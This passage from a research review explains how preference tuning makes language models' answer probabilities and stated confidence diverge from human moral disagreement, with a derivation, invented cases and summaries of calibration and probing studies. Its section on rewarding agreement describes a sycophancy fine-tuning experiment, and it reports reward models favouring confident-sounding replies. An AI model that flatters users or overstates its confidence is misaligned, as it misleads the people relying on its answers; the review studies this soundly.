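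Answer probability would be a good measure of human moral disagreement if it ranked dilemmas as accurately as the probe and a little rescaling brought it close to the human shares. A rank correlation as low as those Deng and colleagues found for their small models would rule this out.

The stated split would do well if it matched the other signals without any labels and shifted in the right direction when the prompt named a different population. An outside auditor could then use it on any chatbot. Studies of subjective tasks suggest it has the best chance of succeeding of any output signal, though it may beat always answering 0.5 by only a small margin on the most divisive cases.

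Stated confidence has the hardest case to make. It would have to fall steadily as people divide, although the question doesn't mention other people.

Different signals might also do well on different dilemmas. The researcher can check this by fitting a small regression on all four signals, using the training topics. If the combination clearly beats the best single signal on new topics, each signal holds some information that the others lack, and using only the best one would lose some of it.

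## What preference tuning does to outputs and to internal readings

Preference tuning may explain why the model in the invented example gave "acceptable" an answer probability of 0.95 in Ruth's case while a probe on its middle layers returned 0.55. The standard training objective can turn a narrow preference into near-certainty even when training works as intended.

### From a 55–45 preference to an 88–12 model

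Suppose developers show raters two replies about Ruth that differ only in the verdict. Reply A calls what she did acceptable, and reply B calls it unacceptable. Of the raters, 55% choose A. In RLHF, developers convert such choices into a score for each reply, the reward $r$. They then train the model to earn high rewards while staying close to the model it started from, which they call the reference:

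$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the tuned model gives to reply $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability the reference model gives to it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ weights the penalty for moving away from the reference.

To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$ while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. At the optimum, $r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ has the same value for every reply, which gives

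$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two replies, $Z$ cancels out of the ratio:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

Developers usually fit rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer A to B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. The reward difference $r_A - r_B$ therefore depends on how the raters split. If 55% prefer A, the difference is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20.

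If the reference model gives both verdicts the same probability, its term in the formula is zero. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model outputs "acceptable" 55% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds become 2.0 and it outputs "acceptable" 88% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for all four invented cases, assuming raters divide as the public does.

| Case | Raters who prefer "acceptable" | β = 1 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.1 |
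|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loan | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Ruth | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Diary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A very large $\beta$ keeps the model at the reference, and a $\beta$ near zero puts nearly all the probability on the majority's verdict.

The result also depends on the base model's probabilities. A base model that had learned from forum threads might already give "acceptable" a probability of 0.55. Tuning it with $\beta = 1$ would raise that to 0.60, because tuning adds the raters' preference to the same preference in the base model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the result would be 0.90.

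Some researchers call this kind of result preference collapse. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) say it occurs when a model prefers the chosen reply over the rejected one at a higher rate than people do. They argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the tuned model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

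With an even reference, the tuned log-odds are the human log-odds divided by $\beta$, which is temperature scaling with $T = \beta$. Multiplying the tuned log-odds by $\beta$ would therefore recover the human log-odds exactly. If the reference leaned toward different verdicts in different cases, no single constant could recover them. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, a model whose reference gave Ruth 0.30 would give her 0.76 after tuning, instead of the 0.88 it would give with an even reference.

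### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the end point of training, and developers may stop long before it.

It also assumes that the reward accurately reflects how raters divide. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons directly, without a reward. For each pair it lowers $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\Delta$ is the increase in the log-odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. If 55 of 100 raters chose reply A, the loss is lowest when $\beta\Delta$ for A over B is 0.20, the same optimum as before. But if the dataset holds only one vote on Ruth's case, the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so there is no optimum. A model that generalises across similar cases will average over many single votes and may still end up near the right value, but a model that memorises the votes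 will become certain of whatever each rater chose.

Raters also compare whole replies, and they may care more about how a reply sounds than which side it takes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. If 70% of raters preferred a reply that sounds sure to one that hedges, whatever the verdict, a model tuned from an even reference with $\beta = 0.1$ would sound sure more than 99.9% of the time. It would do so for both the dinner and Ruth, because the raters' preference doesn't depend on the case.

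So the same training could affect the two output readings differently. Answer probability would become too extreme but still be least extreme for Ruth, because the raters were most divided about her. Stated confidence would become high for every case and stop distinguishing them. This prediction comes from a simplified model that assumes raters vote for the verdict they agree with.

### Evidence up to 2024

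An early test at Anthropic fits the idea that preference tuning sharpens answer probabilities uniformly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions as long as the prompt showed the lettered options. RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but dividing their log-probabilities by 2.5 on all three evaluations largely fixed this. The researchers attributed the miscalibration to reinforcement learning's tendency to collapse a model's predictions toward whatever behaviour earns the most reward. They also cited an earlier gender-bias result in which RLHF models scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature.

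If a single temperature corrects calibration on three different tests, tuning must have left the order of the probabilities mostly intact. But that temperature came from questions with correct answers. It lowers Ruth's 0.95 to 0.76, still well above the human 0.55. Kadavath and colleagues described their test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct. Developers in 2026 use much more reinforcement learning than they did then.

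In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of one model, LLaMA-7B, through both stages of tuning. They tested it on predicting the next token, recalling facts and answering exam questions.

Instruction tuning did most of the harm. The harm was greater with Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that a GPT model generated, than with conversations written by volunteers, and it grew with every extra pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples resemble one another. Reinforcement learning on the Alpaca-tuned model caused no significant further harm, even after three passes.

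That second result is limited evidence that RLHF leaves calibration intact. To save computing power, the paper ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of extra ones. RLHF may have looked harmless because LoRA kept the model from changing much. In the paper's own instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA protected calibration, with changes of around 0.001 per pass. The preferences used for RLHF also came from GPT-4's rankings instead of human raters.

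In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared base and tuned models with human survey answers. Survey questions are closer to Ruth's case than exam questions are. The table shows the models' Jensen–Shannon distance from people's answers. The opinion questions come from international surveys, and the personality test has 120 items.

| Base model and tuned version | Opinions of Americans: base | Opinions of Americans: tuned | Personality test: base | Personality test: tuned |
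|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Tuning increased the distance in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is GPT-3 on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about that row because OpenAI no longer offers the original models, so the two they tested may not be a base model and its tuned version.

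The paper describes Alpaca as an RLHF model, but its developers only instruction-tuned it. The increases in its row, from 0.38 to 0.41 and from 0.22 to 0.32, therefore happened without preference tuning, in line with what Zhu and colleagues found.

The base models weren't close to people either, and some of their advantage may come from spreading probability over all the answers without following the question. A model that does this will usually be closer to a divided population than one that picks a side, as always answering 0.5 was on the Reddit dilemmas. Sorensen and colleagues saw entropy fall after tuning and say that the role of entropy needs more study.

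### Less variety between replies, more within them

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics to Llama 2 7B and its tuned chat version. They sampled five free-form replies per question from each model, and GPT-4 sorted every reply into "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

Most of the base model's replies took one side. Many more of the chat model's replies presented both sides, and its five replies to the same question were much more alike. The chat model's replies were also longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37 for the base model.

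A measure based on repeated sampling would miss this difference. If all five replies explain why people disagree about Ruth, the entropy of their stances is zero, just as it would be if all five said "that was fine". Forcing the model to choose a letter also hides the difference. Anyone testing whether tuning removed a model's awareness of disagreement should therefore look at free replies as well as letters.

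Lake and colleagues also prompted the base model with a few example questions and answers written in the style of an assistant. Its replies to the controversial questions grew to 203 words on average, and its stances varied less from one sample to the next. The prompt made the model behave somewhat like a tuned one without changing its weights, so a drop in the variety of a model's outputs doesn't prove that the model has lost the information behind that variety.

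The study asked about scientific disputes as well as differences of opinion, and it didn't compare the models' stances with a poll. Its results therefore can't show whether the chat model presents both sides more often where people are more divided.

### Separating the training from the chat template

Tuned models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Base models receive plain text, so a comparison between the two may mix up the effect of tuning with the effect of the format.

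Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these by running six tuned models with and without the template, alongside their base versions. The models were Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, each in a small and a large size, and the test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured confidence in four ways. The first was to read the probability of each answer letter. For the other three, they showed the model a proposed answer and read the probability it gave to "true", asked for a percentage, or asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over the six model pairs.

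| Measure | Base model | Tuned model, plain text | Tuned model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Training accounts for most of the increase in every row. For answer probability, the template added 0.027 of the total increase of 0.158, about a sixth. These figures are averages, and the models differ widely. With the template, error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the largest Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma model.

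The study doesn't show which training stage is responsible, because the public tuned models have usually gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning. Zhu and colleagues tested the two stages separately, but on a single model from 2023. Xiao and colleagues tracked a version of Llama 3.1 8B from pretraining through instruction tuning to DPO, and they point out that for many models only the final version is available.

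The template also affects stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same proposed answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. All six models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, an effect they call ownership bias. The average increase was 0.16 for the probability of "true", 0.18 for the percentage and 0.27 for the phrase. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered calibration error by an average of about 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the same three measures.

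Any experiment on moral cases could easily ask about the verdict this way. Usually the model calls Ruth's conduct acceptable and then rates its own verdict, so part of an 85% rating may come from the verdict being its own. The researcher could instead write that a friend considers what Ruth did acceptable and ask how likely that is to be right. On MMLU, models asked this way became less sure rather than agreeing with the user to be polite, but they have less reason to be polite about exam questions than about a friend's moral opinion.

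### Why tuning sometimes seems to help

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions (school science, MMLU and common sense). The calibration error of answer probability rose after tuning in all nine combinations, from about 0.05 to 0.13 on average. The calibration error of stated confidence fell in six of the nine.

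The rise in answer probability is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 72%, but the entropy of its answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 to 0.13. This means the probability became concentrated on fewer answers.

The improvement in stated confidence looks less impressive for Llama 3.1 8B, where the published averages make it possible to see what changed.

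| Questions | Accuracy of the tuned model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error of stated confidence: base | Calibration error of stated confidence: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.330 | 0.085 |
| Common sense | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.240 | 0.159 |
| MMLU | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.166 | 0.237 |

The tuned model's confidence averaged about 91% on all three question sets, although its accuracy varied by 14 points. In each row, the calibration error nearly equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The model was better calibrated on the easy questions because its accuracy there was closer to 91%. The base model's confidence averaged about 48%, which was too low for all three sets.

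This fits the prediction that raters who like sure-sounding replies will push stated confidence to the same high level everywhere.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning made stated confidence worse, but they asked about all four options, three of which are wrong, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen. A model that stated 100% for every option would have an error of 0.75 on the four-option test, not far above the tuned models' 0.61. A researcher could run the same check on moral cases by asking for the model's confidence that Ruth's conduct was acceptable and, separately, that it was unacceptable. If the two numbers add up to well over 100%, neither measures how evenly the case is balanced.

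Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) found an even more mixed pattern in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. The models read commands to a voice assistant and chose the user's intent from a list of 60. Tuning made calibration worse in five of eight pairs and better in three. Two of those three pairs also appear in Proskurina and colleagues' study. For Qwen2.5-7B, tuning reduced calibration error from 0.173 to 0.066 on voice commands but raised it from 0.044 to 0.213 on MMLU. Tuning also improved Llama 3.1 8B's calibration on the commands but worsened it on all three sets of multiple-choice questions.

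The measurement method probably explains part of this. The multiple-choice studies compared the probabilities of a few letters and ignored everything else the model might say. Ganesh and colleagues let the model write freely and used the probability of the entire text it produced. A base model may identify the intent correctly but give a lot of probability to other ways of continuing, so its confidence falls below its accuracy. Tuning trains it to reply with the label alone, which raises its confidence towards its accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues call their measure approximate and note that it depends on the length of the label. For the same reason, a study that scores moral verdicts written as sentences could find that tuning helped, even if the balance between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" had become less like the human split.

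### Rewarding agreement

Preference tuning can also reward a model for agreeing with the user, which is called sycophancy. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding sycophancy alone damages answer probabilities. The study trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. It trained a control version on trivia questions with correct answers.

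On 1,000 MMLU questions, the calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. The difference between the original and sycophantic models is well within chance ($p = 0.38$), so the title overstates the result. Sahoo acknowledges this in the text and uses "collapse" for the state he thinks the trend is heading toward.

The penalty weight in this experiment was 0.1, the same as in the earlier calculation, where 55% became 88%. Applied literally, the formula predicts that a reward difference of 2 between agreeing and contradicting would shift the log-odds by 20, which amounts to practical certainty. The formula doesn't carry over exactly, because the training method standardises the rewards within each group of replies. Still, calibration barely changed, which shows that a model can be far from the optimum when training stops, here after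 750 steps.

The experiment may also show little about the difference between base and tuned models, because the starting model may already have been tuned. Before this training, it corrected the planted answer in two of the three replies that Sahoo sampled, which he attributes to its instruction tuning. If so, the experiment measures the effect of a little more tuning. The training also rewarded written replies, while the test measured the probabilities of the letters A to D. Making a model write more confidently may leave its letter probabilities largely unchanged.

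### The parts of the model that produce the verdict

The studies so far measure only model outputs. Learning how tuning affects the internal computation requires comparing the internals of base and tuned models, and few researchers have done this for moral judgment.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* covers seven base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and their tuned versions. It gave them pairs of short phrases that differ in one detail, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. It then looked for the attention heads that most influenced whether the model continued with a favourable or unfavourable word. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier tokens.

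Each model had a small set of influential attention heads, and the findings were the same before and after tuning. In all 14 models, the ten most influential heads affected judgments about prudence, manners, taste and evidence as much as moral judgments. On 400 longer scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, switching these heads off removed 37–39% of the difference in how the models judged acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1–3% for ten heads chosen at random. Adding one particular direction to the hidden state also shifted moral and other verdicts together in every model.

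This suggests that tuning leaves the general organisation of moral judgment in place. It fits the idea that tuning changes the strength of a verdict more than the way the model reaches it, but the study didn't compare the model's confidence with how people split. It couldn't have done so with these phrases, because it kept only pairs where at least four of five annotators judged the intended version better, which would have excluded a case like Ruth's.

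The researchers also searched for the influential heads separately in each model, so they would have found ten different heads if tuning had shifted the influence to them. They gave the tuned models plain text without a chat template, which removes one confound but leaves open what happens inside a model when someone uses it as a chatbot.

### Refitted probes and frozen probes

After tuning, a researcher can train a new probe on the tuned model's hidden states to test whether a linear classifier can still read information about moral disagreement from them. Reusing the base model's probe unchanged tests whether that information is still encoded in the same direction and on the same scale.

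Suppose a base model stores one number for each case, the log-odds of the human share. The number is 2.94 for the dinner, 0.85 for the loan, 0.20 for Ruth and −2.20 for the diary. A probe reads that number and returns 0.55 for Ruth. The table shows what the two kinds of probe would return for Ruth's case after different changes to the model.

| What tuning does to the number | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
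|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Moves it to another position in the hidden state | Depends on what takes its place | 0.55 |
| Replaces it with 3 or −3, according to the majority | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Only the last change destroys information. The dinner, the loan and Ruth now look identical to any probe, so a refitted probe can do no better than give all three their average share. The frozen probe does badly after three of the four changes, but two of those three destroyed no information, so its failure doesn't show that tuning erased what the model represented about disagreement.

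An intermediate option is to keep the frozen probe's direction and refit only the two numbers of Platt scaling. This would repair the second change but not the third or fourth. Kadavath and colleagues' results show why it can help to treat the scale of scores separately from their order. They trained a classifier to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. After training on trivia alone, the classifier still ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928 compared with 0.987 when arithmetic was included in training. But its probabilities had shifted, and its Brier score was 0.194, far worse than the 0.042 it reached with arithmetic in training. That experiment changed the questions rather than the model, but tuning could have a similar effect on a frozen probe.

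A probe refitted after tuning can overstate what the model retains, because it can learn which topics divide people even if tuning erased the model's representation of the two sides. If the probe does no better than a word-count classifier in either the original or the tuned model, its stable performance shows only that the tuned model still encodes the wording of the text.

The bigger problem is that comparing outputs with a refitted probe can be unfair. A model computes an answer probability by multiplying its last hidden state by a fixed set of weights, much like a probe that nobody refits for the task. If a researcher compares a tuned model's raw answer probabilities with a probe newly trained on its hidden states to predict human splits, the probe has an advantage that is unrelated to where in the model tuning did damage. Even if tuning multiplied every activation by 10, from the first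 layer to the last, the refitted probe would appear unaffected while the answer probabilities would appear badly distorted.

It is fairer to compare the raw answer probability with the frozen probe, and the Platt-scaled answer probability with the probe whose scale has also been refitted. The fully refitted probe then shows how much more a new direction can recover. Earlier studies found that probes had advantages over stated confidence on factual questions, but they didn't compare the tuned models with their base versions, so they don't show what tuning changed.

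### The missing before-and-after test

None of these studies compares how well a probe's probabilities match human splits on moral cases before and after tuning, and it isn't clear that anyone has. The claim that preference tuning harms outputs more than internal readings therefore rests on evidence about outputs, nearly all from exam questions and opinion surveys, and on the observation that the parts of the model that produce moral verdicts work similarly in base and tuned models.

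Testing this would take a model whose developers have published its weights after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after preference tuning. With only the base model and the final one, a researcher can't separate the effects of the two kinds of tuning, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that instruction tuning may cause much of the damage usually blamed on RLHF. The researcher should give all three versions the same dilemmas as plain text, and should also give them to the two tuned versions in their chat template. The template changes the last token of the prompt, where many probes take their reading, so a frozen probe could fail because of the format alone.

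The most informative result would be the change from the second version to the third. If preference tuning made the answer probability too extreme but it still ranked the dilemmas by how much they divide people, as the formula predicts for raters who vote on the verdict, Platt scaling fitted on a few hundred dilemmas would bring it most of the way back to the human shares. A single temperature did much the same for Kadavath and colleagues. A probe would then add little. If the ranking got worse while the refitted probe's ranking stayed the same, tuning would have removed information from the output that the hidden states still contain.

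A third possibility is that the refitted probe also gets worse, because the training objective doesn't reward the model for retaining information about the minority view.
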